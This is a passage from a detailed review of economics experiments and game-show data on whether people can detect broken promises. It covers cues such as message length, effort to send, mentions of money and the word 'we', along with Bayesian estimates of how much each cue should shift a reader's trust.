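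The changes in evaluators' estimates after the speeches are weak evidence that they could tell honest players from liars. Only 35 predictions were about honest players, and there were only about five such players. Evaluators had also started out unusually doubtful of them, giving them a 43 percent chance of cooperating before the speeches, compared with 56 percent for the liars. Afterwards the figures were 53 and 52 percent. Belot and colleagues found elsewhere in their data that low estimates tended to rise and high ones to fall whatever the player did, which could account for much of the change.

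### Text, sound and video

Babutsidze, Hanaki and Zylbersztejn (2021), in *Nonverbal content and trust*, tested whether seeing and hearing a speaker helps people judge a message. They filmed 41 Senders in the die game, each speaking to a row of Receivers for about 25 seconds on average. They then recruited 217 new Receivers in Nice and gave each of them ten of the messages as video, as sound only or as a written transcript. The new Receivers chose In or Out after each message. Their pay depended on what one of those ten Senders, picked at random, had done.

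Hearing or seeing Senders made Receivers more trusting but no better at choosing whom to trust. Receivers trusted the Sender after 37 percent of transcripts, 44 percent of sound recordings and 49 percent of videos. With transcripts, they trusted 37.3 percent of the Senders who had cooperated and 35.3 percent of those who had not. The figures were 45.5 and 42.5 percent with sound recordings, and 49.2 and 48.8 percent with videos.

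Receivers who read or watched the message were 13 percentage points more likely to go In after a promise than after another message, and those who only heard it were 19 points more likely. They were right to respond this way, since 71 percent of the Senders who promised had cooperated, compared with 50 percent of the others. This response alone would make Receivers trust cooperators 3 or 4 points more than defectors, because 15 of the 25 cooperators had promised and only 6 of the 16 defectors had. The actual gaps were no larger than that. As in Chen and Houser's experiment, there is no sign that Receivers picked up any clue to honesty other than whether the Sender had promised.

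These Receivers also trusted too little. In this sample 61 percent of Senders had cooperated, so going In was worth about €6.10 on average, while staying Out paid €5. Receivers who watched the videos could expect to earn more than those who read transcripts, but only because they trusted more often and trusting paid more on average in this sample. In a sample with enough defectors, the extra trust would have cost them money.

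The transcripts are an imperfect test of written promises because they reproduce spontaneous speech, including hesitations and slips of the tongue, while someone writing a note can choose words more carefully. Chen and Houser's handwritten messages are closer to the emails and letters people judge in practice, and the gap in that study was about as small.

| Study | What people judged | Extra trust in honest or cooperative people |
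|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo | Truths and lies, mostly with sound and picture | 9 points |
| Belot and colleagues | Television finalists | 7 points |
| Chen and Houser | Handwritten promises | 2 points |
| Babutsidze and colleagues | Transcripts | 2 points |
| Babutsidze and colleagues | Sound recordings | 3 points |
| Babutsidze and colleagues | Videos | under 1 point |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Belot and colleagues measured average stated probabilities, while the other figures are for yes-or-no decisions. Only Chen and Houser's figure compares promises with other promises.

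### Would people do better if more were at stake?

Critics of lie-detection research often object that the tasks are trivial, so judges who earn nothing for spotting a lie may not try very hard, and people telling harmless lies may show no strain. The first objection applies to most of Bond and DePaulo's evidence, since barely 12 percent of their groups of judges had any special incentive to be right.

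It applies less well to the promise experiments, all of which paid for good judgment. Chen and Houser paid for only two predictions out of 20 or 60, so an Evaluator had little to gain from rereading any one message. Babutsidze and colleagues' Receivers had more reason to concentrate, because going In meant giving up a certain €5 for a chance of €12. None of the experiments compared paid with unpaid readers of the same messages, so they don't show how much payment helps, but paid readers still made many mistakes.

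Higher stakes for the speaker may make lies slightly easier to detect. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, Bond and DePaulo found that judges distinguished truths from lies somewhat better when speakers were motivated. But across the whole literature, accuracy was 53.4 percent for unmotivated speakers and 53.9 percent for motivated ones. Motivated speakers also looked less honest even when they were telling the truth. Players in the Dutch game show had a great deal of money at stake and were on television, yet viewers could not tell which voluntary promises were false.

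Professional experience does not seem to make much difference either. In 20 comparisons, experts such as police officers, judges and auditors were no more accurate than other people who assessed the same statements.

A better objection is that these experiments give people too little contact with the person they judge. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three studies in which people met briefly before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and reanalysed the data from all known experiments of this type. They concluded that people can predict a partner's choice better than chance, even when the partner has an incentive to deceive them. The original experiment, by Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), let participants talk for 30 minutes and make promises. Belot and colleagues dispute that result because it relied on the same chance formula as Chen and Houser's, and because always predicting cooperation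 would have been as accurate.

The type of conversation may also affect accuracy. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) concluded, as their title states, that defectors cannot be detected during small talk with strangers. There is better evidence that familiarity with the speaker matters. Bond and DePaulo report 56 percent accuracy for judges who had already seen or heard the person, compared with 52 percent for those who had not.

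Even if conversation helps, the reader of a single written promise cannot ask an unexpected question or compare the note with how the writer normally sounds. Bond and DePaulo add that people outside the laboratory seldom catch a lie from the way someone tells it. They usually find out days or months later, from physical evidence or other people. People outside the laboratory may also know what the speaker stood to gain, which experimenters often hide from judges. Evaluators in Chen and Houser's experiment knew the payoffs, but every Sender faced the same ones, so knowing them could not help evaluators tell one Sender from another.

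*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, gives two possible reasons why readers do so badly. They may rely on the wrong cues, or there may be few valid cues to find. Training or software could improve on human judgment if readers are using the wrong cues, but nothing that works from the text alone will help much if valid cues are scarce. Chen and Houser's data offer some support for the first explanation. Their Evaluators trusted longer promises more, though Senders were no more likely to keep them, and overlooked mentions of money, which were more common in broken promises.

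## Are longer and more carefully written promises more honest?

Readers tend to trust a promise more when it is long or spells out what will happen, and perhaps when it took work to send. But a Sender who plans to defect also wants the Receiver to believe her and can take just as much care, so care need not indicate honesty. Researchers have found little evidence that Senders keep careful promises more often, although most of their tests could have missed a modest difference.

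### Longer promises

Chen and Houser expected readers to trust long messages more, based on a psychological theory that people often judge a message by its surface features. Strong arguments tend to be long and detailed, so people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength.

The Evaluators behaved as the theory predicts. When a message was ten words longer, the share of Evaluators who classed it as a promise was about 8 percentage points higher. When a promise was ten words longer, the share who trusted its writer was 3 points higher. Both estimates control for the writer's sex and whether the message mentioned money or used words such as "we".

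Senders did not keep longer promises more often. Broken promises averaged 18.3 words and kept ones 12.6, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. With the other features held constant, ten extra words were associated with a 4-percentage-point lower chance that the Sender kept the promise, but Chen and Houser do not report this association as significant.

They also give separate figures for promises longer than the median message. The figures for the shorter promises follow by subtraction.

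| Promises | Number | Trust rate | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than the median message | 38 | 72% | 47% |
| Other promises | 24 | 69% | 75% |

Evaluators trusted short and long promises about equally, but Senders kept far more of the short ones. A Receiver in the token game breaks even when two thirds of promises are kept, so at these rates Receivers should have gone In after short promises and stayed Out after long ones. It would be a mistake to adopt that as a rule, because with only 62 promises, a gap of this size is on the border of what chance could produce. Long notes also have more room to mention money or say "we", and both were more common in broken promises.

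Senders seem to write more when the Receiver is harder to persuade. Messages averaged 14 words in Chen and Houser's second setting, where persuasion was harder, compared with 8 in the first. A long message may therefore show only that the Sender badly wants the Receiver's trust, and a defector wants that as much as a cooperator does.

### A thousand online messages

Bradley collected far more messages, 1,004 in all, in the summer of 2020 from participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant wrote one message as Sender, which went to the next ten people to arrive, and acted as Receiver for the previous ten. Four research assistants read the messages, and Bradley counted a message as a promise if at least three of them did, which gave 389 promises. The messages had a median length of 40 characters, compared with 110 in Charness and Dufwenberg's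 laboratory.

Long messages are more likely to contain a promise, so simply comparing long messages with short ones would partly compare promises with small talk. Bradley therefore controlled for literal meaning, using the four categories below. The averages come from his regressions.

| Literal meaning | Receivers who went In | Senders who chose Left |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 53% |
| Asks for In only | 61% | 57% |
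| Promises Left only | 68% | 76% |
| Both | 72% | 72% |

Receivers were right to trust promises more, but they also responded to requests, which were almost uninformative. Senders who only asked Receivers to go In were not significantly more likely to cooperate than those who neither asked nor promised, yet Receivers trusted them 15 percentage points more often. Receivers who went In earned an average of 9.1 tokens after a promise of Left but 6.9 after a request alone, less than the 8 they would have earned by staying Out.

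Before Bradley controlled for literal meaning, an extra ten words was associated with 10 points more trust and 6 points more cooperation. With the control, trust rose by only 5 points and cooperation by 3, and the increase in cooperation could easily be due to chance. Longer messages were therefore a slightly better sign of cooperation, but largely because they were more likely to contain a promise. Among messages that say the same thing, Bradley estimated more cooperation from Senders who wrote longer messages, while Chen and Houser estimated less. Neither estimate is significant, so there is no good reason to treat length as a sign of honesty or dishonesty.

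When Bradley also controlled for which of the most common words each message contained, length no longer predicted trust. This suggests that readers may be responding to what the extra words say rather than to length itself. But longer messages almost always contain more of those common words, so this test could miss a real effect of length.

### More detailed promises

To study content more closely, Bradley had a computer sort the messages by similarity into groups. His simplest measure of similarity divides the number of words two messages share by the number of distinct words across the two. "I will choose Left" and "I will choose Right" share three words out of five, so they score 0.6 despite promising opposite things. A clustering algorithm picks typical messages and assigns each of the others to the one it fits best. Bradley repeated this with a measure that recognises related words,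 such as "Hi" and "Hello", and with different settings, which produced between 16 and 112 groups.

For each group of messages, he calculated how far trust and cooperation differed from what the messages' literal meaning and length would predict. For example, if Receivers go In after 68 percent of all messages that promise Left, but after 78 percent of those in one group, something else about the messages in that group makes Receivers more likely to trust them.

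Many of the most trusted messages have three parts: a request that the Receiver choose In, a promise to choose Left, and a statement of the result, such as 12 tokens for each player. Receivers chose In 16 points more often than predicted after one group of 13 such messages, which also said "please". After a group of 24 messages typified by "I will choose Left", they chose In 7 points less often than predicted. But Receivers also responded well to vaguer messages, such as "lets try and be fair".

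The version with 27 groups is the most useful for comparing detailed messages with bare ones, because its groups are larger.

| Type of message | Number | Trust compared with prediction | Cooperation compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, promise and "12 tokens" | 103 | +5 points | +5 points |
| The same, with "please" | 64 | +5 points | −11 points |
| Request, promise and "most money" | 48 | +6 points | +6 points |
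| Request, promise and "best" or "maximum" result | 44 | +6 points | +3 points |
| Brief request and promise | 37 | −7 points | −11 points |
| Promise of Left if the Receiver chooses In | 83 | −1 point | +14 points |

Across the four detailed groups (259 messages), Receivers were about 5 points more trusting than predicted, and Senders were about 1 point more cooperative, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way on the Sender figure. Receivers may therefore have given detailed promises too much credit, or about the right amount. They may also have been right to doubt the brief messages, whose writers cooperated less often than predicted, though the difference was not statistically significant.

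Bradley's test of Senders is much weaker than his test of readers because each message had ten readers but only one writer. The 13 detailed messages produced 130 decisions about trust but only 13 about cooperation. The standard error was about 5 points for trust and 14 for cooperation, so the Senders' cooperation rate would have had to differ from the prediction by about 27 points for the difference to be significant. Bradley warns against treating the lack of a significant difference as evidence that detailed promises deceive people.

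With 112 groups tested, chance alone should make five or six appear significant at the 5 percent level. Bradley lists at least 18 significant results for trust, too many to dismiss as chance, but only eight for cooperation. The one significant cooperation result in the table, for promises to choose Left if the Receiver chooses In, may therefore be due to chance. It could also be a sign of honesty that Receivers overlooked, since they gave these promises no extra trust, but it needs testing on new messages.

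The finding that Receivers distrust bare promises also depends on how the computer groups the messages. With the measure that recognises related words, one group contained 115 brief promises of Left. Receivers trusted these only 2 points less than predicted, and the difference was not significant.

Bradley also noticed that the least trusted messages were often ungrammatical or confused. He concludes that readers distrust badly written messages, although their writers are not significantly less trustworthy than others who say the same thing. This impression comes from reading the groups, not from counting errors, and several of the groups with the least cooperative Senders also contained poor messages. A reader may reasonably worry that someone who writes "I choose player A" has not understood the game and could pick either option. A Sender who mentions the 12 tokens at least shows that they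 know what Left does.

### Promises that take work to send

Detailed promises contain more information, show more understanding and take more effort than bare ones. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, tried to isolate effort by keeping the words the same.

Senders in this experiment could either send the message "I will choose Left" or send nothing. Sending the message required moving 0, 1, 3, 8 or 20 on-screen sliders to target positions, depending on the group, and Receivers knew how many. Moving 20 sliders took about a minute, and the whole study took about eight. Each person played once as Sender and five times as Receiver, with the same payoffs as in the token game. Bradley reports 204 participants, but his regressions include 248 Senders, and he does not explain the difference.

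Receivers trusted Senders who sent a promise more than Senders who sent nothing, even when the promise took no effort. Charness and Dufwenberg, by contrast, found that a prepared promise did not promote trust. Chen and Houser suggested that readers may dismiss a prepared promise because it is short and seems to take little effort, so one might expect the sliders to make it more convincing.

Among promises that required at least one slider, trust rose by 0.6 points per slider, or about 12 points between one slider and twenty. If effort made no difference, a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 1.4 percent of the time (p = 0.014). When Bradley included promises that required no sliders, the trend fell to 0.4 points per slider and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

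The free promises matter because they are the natural point of comparison. In *Three Essays in Experimental Economics* (2024), the Virginia Tech dissertation that contains both of his studies, Bradley compares the groups in pairs. Receivers trusted promises that took three sliders about as often as free ones, and those that took eight slightly less often. They trusted promises that took twenty sliders more than free ones, but not significantly (p = 0.129). The odd result is for a single slider, which made Receivers *less* trusting than no slider at all. Most of the significant differences between groups come from comparisons with this one. (The labels can mislead here, because "High" effort means three sliders in this experiment and eight in the follow-up.)

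There is no obvious reason why moving one slider should make a promise less believable, so the low figure may be due to chance. If it is, so is much of the upward trend. Each participant also made five decisions as Receiver, and if the analysis treated these as independent, it overstated how certain the trend is.

Senders did not keep promises more often when sending them took more work. The estimated keep rate fell by 0.2 points per slider, which chance could easily explain. But this test was also weak, because the data are compatible with anything from about 24 points less cooperation to 17 points more between one slider and twenty, and a 17-point increase would exceed the rise in trust.

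### Acting on a cue without believing it

Bradley also asked participants how often they thought Senders who promised would choose Left. Their average answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Receivers seemed to put more trust in promises that took more effort, even though they did not rate them as more reliable.

Bradley's explanation is that Receivers choose In partly to be kind to the Sender. Choosing In raises the Sender's payoff from 8 tokens to at least 12, whatever the Sender then does. A Receiver who sees that a stranger has worked for a minute to send a message may want to reward that work, even if she doubts the promise.

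But her belief may also have changed by too little for the survey to detect. If many Receivers are close to the break-even point of two thirds, raising their estimates from 65 to 68 percent would change many decisions but hardly move the average. Bradley acknowledges that his evidence is somewhat weak, because he treats the lack of a significant difference in beliefs as a sign that they stayed the same.

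In the spring of 2024 he ran a follow-up with 103 participants, designed to remove the effect of beliefs. After a Sender had done the work and sent the promise, the computer sometimes replaced the Sender's choice with a coin flip, and the Receiver learned this before she decided. The promise then couldn't help her predict what she would earn. Going In earned her 6 tokens on average, compared with 8 for staying Out, but it raised the Sender's average earnings from 8 to 18. If Receivers like to reward effort, they should still go In more often when the Sender has done more work.

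They did not do so to a significant extent. But they also did not trust promises more than silence when the Sender's own choice counted, although people had done so in the first experiment and in many earlier studies. Bradley suspects that the possible coin flip confused people and calls the results inconclusive. The follow-up also compared one slider with eight, and the first experiment had found only borderline evidence of a difference between those two (p = 0.052), so the follow-up might well have missed a real effect even if everyone had understood the rules.

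Chen and Houser's Evaluators trusted longer promises, and they must have thought these were more reliable, because they earned money only by guessing correctly. They cannot have been trying to reward effort, because their guesses had no effect on the Senders' earnings. A belief that long messages are strong fits their behaviour, but it cannot explain the slider results, where every promise had the same four words. Bradley's first set of Receivers read freely written messages and also decided how much the Senders could earn, so they may have both held this belief and wanted to reward effort.

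People sometimes say that they find a message more sincere when the sender has to give something up to send it. Bradley cites experiments by Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009) and later colleagues, in which participants read about an imaginary wrongdoer and judged an apology more genuine if it involved a sacrifice, even when the victim gained nothing from it. These participants had no money at stake. An apology may also concern a relationship that both people want to save, whereas strangers in a one-shot game have no such relationship.

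### When could effort be a sign of honesty?

Economists' theory of costly signalling describes when an action that takes effort or resources reveals what someone is like. Such an action signals honesty only if it demands less of honest people than of dishonest people, or if honest people gain more from it.

The token game fails this test if players care only about tokens and guilt. Suppose extra effort raises the chance that the Receiver goes In by 25 percentage points. A Sender who will choose Left gains 4 tokens if the Receiver trusts her, so the effort is worth 1 token to her on average. A Sender who will defect by choosing Right gains 16, so it is worth 4. If the effort costs 2 tokens, only the defector has a reason to make it. If it costs less than 1 token, both Senders do, and the Receiver learns nothing from it.

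Guilt does not change this, because a Sender also avoids it if the Receiver stays Out. The result would be different for a Sender who enjoys cooperating. If she prefers Left to Right because the pleasure is worth more to her than the 12 tokens she gives up, being trusted is worth more than 16 tokens to her in total, and she has a stronger reason than a defector to work for that trust. Bradley makes a similar point about models in which people burn money to show that they are serious. Such models could explain his results only if some Senders valued the chance to be trustworthy above their own earnings, which he does not find plausible.

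The slider task probably also took too little effort to put many people off. The median amount participants said they would pay to skip it was zero tokens. In Bradley's regression counts, 91 percent of Senders promised when promising required no sliders (48 of 53), and 82 percent did when it required at least one (160 of 195). If the work had discouraged mainly defectors, the remaining promises should have been more reliable, but there was no sign of that.

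Writing a detailed promise by hand has the same weakness. Someone who lies about the past has to invent facts that fit together, but a Sender who promises 12 tokens each can take every detail from the instructions, whatever she plans to do. She can now also have a language model write the promise for her. A deposit that Senders lose if they choose Right would work better, because those who keep their word would lose nothing, but the promise would then no longer be cheap talk.

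## Do mentions of money, "we" or an explicit commitment give a promise away?

The choice of words in a promise might show whether the Sender will keep it, though neither its length nor the effort behind it reliably does. In Chen and Houser's experiment, broken promises mentioned money three times as often as kept ones, and readers took no notice. Broken promises also contained "we" and "us" more often, but in Bradley's larger sample those words were associated with cooperation. The best evidence on explicit commitments such as "I will" comes from a British television game show, where contestants who said outright that they would share the money did so more often than those who only hinted at it.

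### Promises that mention money

Chen and Houser counted a message as mentioning money if it discussed payoffs, even without naming a sum. By that definition, 15 of the 26 broken promises (58 percent) mentioned money, compared with 7 of the 36 kept ones (19 percent). If mentioning money were unrelated to keeping promises, a difference this large would appear in only about two of every thousand samples.

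The table compares promises with and without each cue. The figures for promises without the cue follow by subtraction.

| Promises | Number | Trust rate | Keep rate | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention money | 22 | 71% | 32% | 43% |
| Do not mention money | 40 | 71% | 73% | 58% |
| Use "we" or "us" | 23 | 71% | 35% | 46% |
| Do not use "we" or "us" | 39 | 71% | 72% | 57% |

Evaluators judged 43 percent of the promises that mentioned money correctly, which is worse than a coin toss. Senders broke 68 percent of these promises, so someone who trusted 71 percent of them at random would be right 42 percent of the time (0.71 × 0.32 + 0.29 × 0.68). The Evaluators' accuracy is what one would expect if they ignored the mention of money rather than misread it.

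In Chen and Houser's published results, readers were equally likely to trust promises with and without a mention of money. In the regressions, mentioning money lowers trust by 1 or 2 percentage points, well within the range of chance. The article's introduction correctly reports that readers failed to respond to the cue, but its discussion and the abstract of the 2013 working paper mistakenly claim that readers trust promises more when money is mentioned.

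Evaluators did not trust defectors more for mentioning money, so it is hard to explain these mentions as a successful trick. If mentioning money had increased trust, defectors would have had a reason to do it, and evaluators would have done better to ignore it.

### Why would money go with broken promises?

Chen and Houser suggest that mentioning money turns the exchange into a business deal. They cite research on "crowding out", in which a payment or fine displaces goodwill and leads people to think about their own interests. They also cite Vohs, Mead and Goode (2006), who found that people became less helpful after reminders of money. If they are right, writing about dollars makes a Sender more willing to take the money.

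One difficulty is that every Sender had just read instructions that gave the payoffs in dollars. They all had money in mind already, so writing about it would have to add a good deal to the instructions' effect.

Perhaps the influence runs the other way, and the Senders who care most about money are the most likely to write about it. Defectors may also mention the payoffs to give the Receiver a reason to believe them, while a Sender who means to cooperate may think it enough to say that she will choose Left.

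Chen and Houser's broad definition of a promise could matter too. It could include a message like "We can both earn more this way," which doesn't say what the writer will do, so some of the money promises may have committed their writers to very little.

An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by forbidding a random half of the Senders to mention payoffs. The ban should raise cooperation if writing about money makes people selfish. If selfish people simply like to write about money, it would remove the cue without changing cooperation. Chen and Houser observed only what Senders chose to write, so their data cannot show which explanation is right.

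### "We", "us" and "let's"

Chen and Houser had expected words such as "we" to make a promise more convincing, because they suggest that the writer and reader belong to the same group. They cite Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2006), who found that people used "we" and "us" more with members of their own group, and that those who used these words were more willing to make and keep promises to do favours.

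In their own data, though, 15 of the 26 broken promises (58 percent) contained "we", "us" or "let's", compared with 8 of the 36 kept ones (22 percent). With length, the writer's sex and mentions of money held constant, Senders who used these words were 22 percentage points less likely to keep the promise, but the standard error was 17 points, so this could be chance. The effects of "we" and mentions of money are also hard to separate, since a sentence like "we can both get $10" contains both.

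Bradley tested about 50 of the most common words in his messages at once, holding literal meaning constant. The table shows how much each word changed the chance that Receivers went In and that Senders chose Left. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Word | Trust | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| "we" | +5 points* | +14 points* |
| "'s" (mostly in "let's") | 0 points | +16 points* |
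| "fair" | +5 points* | +11 points |
| "can" | +5 points* | −14 points* |
| "maximize" | +7 points* | −15 points |
| "right" | −13 points* | −22 points* |

The result for "right" comes largely from Senders who announced they would choose Right and then did. Bradley suggests that some people strongly dislike lying but do not mind an unfair outcome.

"Can" is the only word in Bradley's list that significantly raised trust and lowered cooperation, as one would expect from successful deception. Bradley attributes this to chance. With 50 words, two or three should appear significant for cooperation even if none matters, and only eight did. The word also illustrates the limits of the method, because senders typically used it in phrases such as "so we can get the most tokens", which contain one word that predicts cooperation and another that predicts defection by the same amount.

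The experiments differ in several ways that might explain why their results for "we" are opposite. In Chen and Houser's game, the Sender was trying to draw the Receiver away from an existing partner, player A, so "we" meant the Sender and Receiver without A. The token game had no third player to exclude. Chen and Houser also compared promises with other promises, while Bradley's estimate covers every kind of message, including friendly ones that promise nothing specific. Finally, Chen and Houser's Senders wrote by hand in a laboratory, while Bradley's were online workers typing short messages for small sums.

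The two studies may not conflict, however. Chen and Houser also ran a regression on all 80 messages that controlled for whether each was a promise, which is closer to what Bradley did. In that regression, "we" lowered cooperation by 21 points, with a standard error of 18. In Bradley's, it raised cooperation by 14 points, with a standard error of about 6. The estimates differ by 35 points, but the standard error of that difference is 19, so chance could account for it. Bradley's estimate deserves more weight because it is much more precise, but neither estimate justifies treating "we" as a sign that the writer won't cooperate.

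"Maximize" looks more like Chen and Houser's money cue. When Bradley sorted the messages into 112 groups, one group held 9 appeals such as "let's maximize OUR bonuses". The Senders of these messages cooperated 45 points less often than predicted, but Receivers trusted the messages as much as others with the same literal meaning. When he sorted with the measure that accounts for related words, the Senders of a similar group of 14 messages cooperated 35 points less often than predicted, and Receivers trusted those messages 10 points more than predicted. Bradley calls this his only significant evidence of effective deception.

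This evidence is thin. Both groups come from the same 1,004 messages, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Senders of 42 messages about making "the most for both of us", which means almost the same as "maximize", cooperated 25 points more often than predicted. Senders who combined "maximize" or "best" with a request for In and an explicit promise of Left cooperated about as often as predicted. Appeals to maximize seem to be a bad sign, if at all, only when the Sender doesn't say what she will do.

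### Explicit commitments on *Golden Balls*

A Sender who writes "let's maximize our bonuses" and then takes everything can claim to have done what she said, because Left and Right both produce 24 tokens in total. Statements like this are *malleable*, meaning that they let the speaker deny having lied. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) tested whether people who plan to defect prefer such statements. If defectors dislike lying outright, they should choose something vaguer than "I will", and an explicit commitment should then be a better sign of cooperation.

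Their data came from *Golden Balls*, a British game show that aired from 2007 to 2009. Four strangers began each episode with golden balls that contained sums of money. Each player could see what was in her hidden balls and could lie about it to the others. The players voted one person out after each of the first two rounds, and a random draw then set the jackpot, which averaged more than $20,000.

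In the final, the two remaining contestants talked briefly and then each secretly chose a ball marked "split" or one marked "steal". The payoffs worked as on the Dutch game show. If both players split, they shared the jackpot; if only one stole, that player took all of it; and if both stole, they got nothing. A contestant who cares only about money should steal, because stealing pays twice as much as splitting if the opponent splits, and both choices pay nothing if the opponent steals.

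The researchers transcribed the conversations in 282 episodes and sorted what the 564 finalists said about their own choice. They left out a handful of episodes, including one in which a finalist promised to steal and then hand over half of the money. A statement was explicit if it said what the contestant would do, and implicit if it only suggested this. It was conditional if it depended on what the opponent did. The figures below come from an earlier version of the study in Turmunkh's doctoral thesis, *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas* (2017).

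| Type of statement | Example | Contestants who used it | Share who split | Change in chance of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, unconditional | "I will split" | 211 | 66% | +22 points |
| Implicit, unconditional | "I want to split" | 316 | 58% | +12 points |
| Explicit, conditional | "I will split if you split" | 39 | 59% | +5 points |
| Implicit, conditional | "I think we should split" | 180 | 48% | −3 points |

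Contestants who made none of these statements split only 32 percent of the time. Many contestants made several, so the same person can appear in more than one row. The last column therefore shows an estimate of how much each type of statement added when the contestant's other statements, age, sex and several features of the game were held constant. Only the two unconditional types made a significant difference, and saying the same thing twice added nothing.

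The pattern fits the theory. A contestant who said "I will split" and stole has plainly lied. One who said "I want to split" can say she did want to but changed her mind, and one who said "I will split if you split" can say she didn't trust her opponent. Still, the difference between "I will" and "I want to" is not well established. Turmunkh's p-value of 0.045 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would not reach the 5 percent level.

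Implicit statements also differed more in how well they predicted splitting than the theory allows. Contestants who appealed to their character, for example by saying "It is not in my nature to steal", were 24 points more likely to split, about the same as those who said "I will split". Those who mentioned viewers' disapproval were 17 points more likely to split, and those who said they had come on the show to split were 16 points more likely. Saying "You can trust me" made no difference. Turmunkh classes all four kinds of implicit statement as malleable. Contestants may find it just as unpleasant to lie about what sort of person they are as to lie about what they will do. If so, how much room a statement leaves for denial isn't the only thing that matters. But only 27 contestants appealed to their character, and the true effect could be from about 9 to 39 points.

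The categories depend on decisions that another researcher might make differently. Turmunkh codes "we will split" as conditional because it refers to a joint action, although many listeners would hear it as a plain promise. "I want to split" could mean that the contestant wants to pick the split ball or that she wants both of them to share, and Turmunkh assumes the first. Short answers such as "Yeah" count as empty talk because the opponent may have pressed the speaker for them. *Promises and cooperation* (2010), a study of another television game show, gives some support for that last decision, since it concluded that people avoid volunteering lies but may lie freely when they feel compelled to answer.

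The show reveals less about whether listeners recognise an explicit commitment. Contestants were no more likely to split when their opponent had said "I will split", but they may still have believed it, because a selfish contestant who was certain that her opponent would split would gain by stealing. In *Split or Steal?*, an earlier study of the same show, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) also found little evidence that contestants' choices depended on how likely their opponents were to cooperate. To measure whether people use such cues, researchers would need to ask outsiders to predict the choices, as Belot and colleagues did with the Dutch show.

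It is also unclear how much of this applies to a private note. Contestants were about to appear on national television, where friends and employers would see them lie. That could make them more reluctant than usual to tell an outright lie. Turmunkh points out that being on television could also have the opposite effect, since contestants may not want to look bad at a game that rewards skilful lying. Contestants who had lied about their hidden balls earlier in the show were no less likely to split in the final, so they seem to have regarded those lies as part of the game.

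### Explicit promises in trust games

Conditional promises were a poor sign on *Golden Balls* but a good one in Bradley's token game, where Senders who promised Left if the Receiver chose In cooperated 14 points more often than predicted. The games' rules may explain the difference. *Golden Balls* contestants chose at the same moment, so "if you split" gave those who stole an excuse. In the token game, the Sender's choice counts only if the Receiver has chosen In, so a Sender who promises Left on that condition has no excuse for choosing Right.

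So to judge how malleable a promise is, a reader has to ask whether the writer could take the money and still claim to have told the truth. Looking for the word "if" is not enough.

The contrast between explicit and implicit promises is much less clear in Bradley's data. Senders who only promised Left cooperated over 20 points more often than those who neither promised it nor asked for In, but the second group includes senders of greetings and nonsense as well as hints. Senders who suggested they "work together" cooperated 20 points more often than predicted, and those who wrote about making the most for both players did so 25 points more often than predicted, which puts both roughly level with senders of explicit promises.

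These are the successes from a search through 27 groups, so they probably look better than they are. Another group of vague messages, such as "ALL THE BEST", fell 24 points short of its prediction. Bradley's results suggest that implicit promises, as a class, are less predictable than explicit ones.

An explicit commitment has one advantage over a mention of money as a cue. If readers learned to distrust promises that mention money, defectors could easily leave it out, and the cue would soon stop working. Defectors would find it harder to fake an "I will" if they dislike telling outright lies. But on *Golden Balls*, a third of the contestants who said "I will" stole anyway, so the dislike of lying is either weak or far from universal.

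### Updating on a mention of money

Bayes' rule shows how much a cue should change a reader's mind. The reader multiplies the odds that a typical promise is true by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the share of kept promises that contain the cue divided by the share of broken promises that contain it.

Chen and Houser's Senders kept 36 promises and broke 26, a keep rate of 58 percent. They mentioned money in 19 percent of the promises they kept and 58 percent of those they broke, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.34. A mention of money therefore lowers the probability that a promise is true from 58 to 32 percent.

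The absence of any mention of money is also informative. Eighty-one percent of kept promises and 42 percent of broken ones did not mention it, so the likelihood ratio is 1.9. This raises the odds that a promise will be kept to about 2.6 to 1, a probability of 73 percent.

In Bradley's token game, staying Out earns a Receiver 8 tokens, and going In earns the same on average if two thirds of promises are true. By these figures, going In would earn her an average of 3.8 tokens after a promise that mentions money and 8.7 after one that doesn't, so she should go In only when the promise doesn't mention money. If she followed this rule for all 62 promises, she would average about 8.5 tokens, compared with 8 for always staying Out and 7 for always going In. This example combines promises from one game with payoffs from another, and Senders might well have written and behaved differently if they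 had been playing for tokens.

These probabilities are the keep rates in the first table, so the calculation is useful only for promises with a different overall keep rate from Chen and Houser's. In the $7 version of Charness and Dufwenberg's die game, Senders kept 83 percent of their promises. If mentions of money were equally informative there, a promise that mentioned money would have a 63 percent chance of being true, below the 70 percent that a Receiver needed, and a promise that didn't would have a 90 percent chance.

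It would be a mistake to multiply by a second ratio for "we" as well, because that would count some of the same evidence twice. That ratio is 0.39, and using both would lower the chance that a promise with both cues is true to about 15 percent. This figure is valid only if the cues are unrelated among kept promises and among broken ones, and phrases such as "we can both earn more" suggest that they aren't.

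A reader who distrusted every promise that mentioned money and trusted all the others would have been right about 44 of the 62 promises, or 71 percent. The Evaluators were right 53 percent of the time. This comparison favors the rule, because the rule was derived from the same promises used to test it. A reader who instead distrusted every promise that used "we" would have been right about 43 promises.

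The keep rates are also imprecise because there are so few promises. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 16 to 53 percent for promises that mention money and about 57 to 84 percent for the others. The first interval lies below the two-thirds threshold, while the second includes it. A Receiver in the token game therefore has better grounds for staying Out when a promise mentions money than for going In when it doesn't.

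### Does the money result hold up?

Chen and Houser compared kept and broken promises on four features: money, "we", length and the writer's sex. Testing more features makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance. But for money, the probability of a chance result is still below 1 percent after multiplying it by four, a standard correction, so testing several features isn't the main problem.

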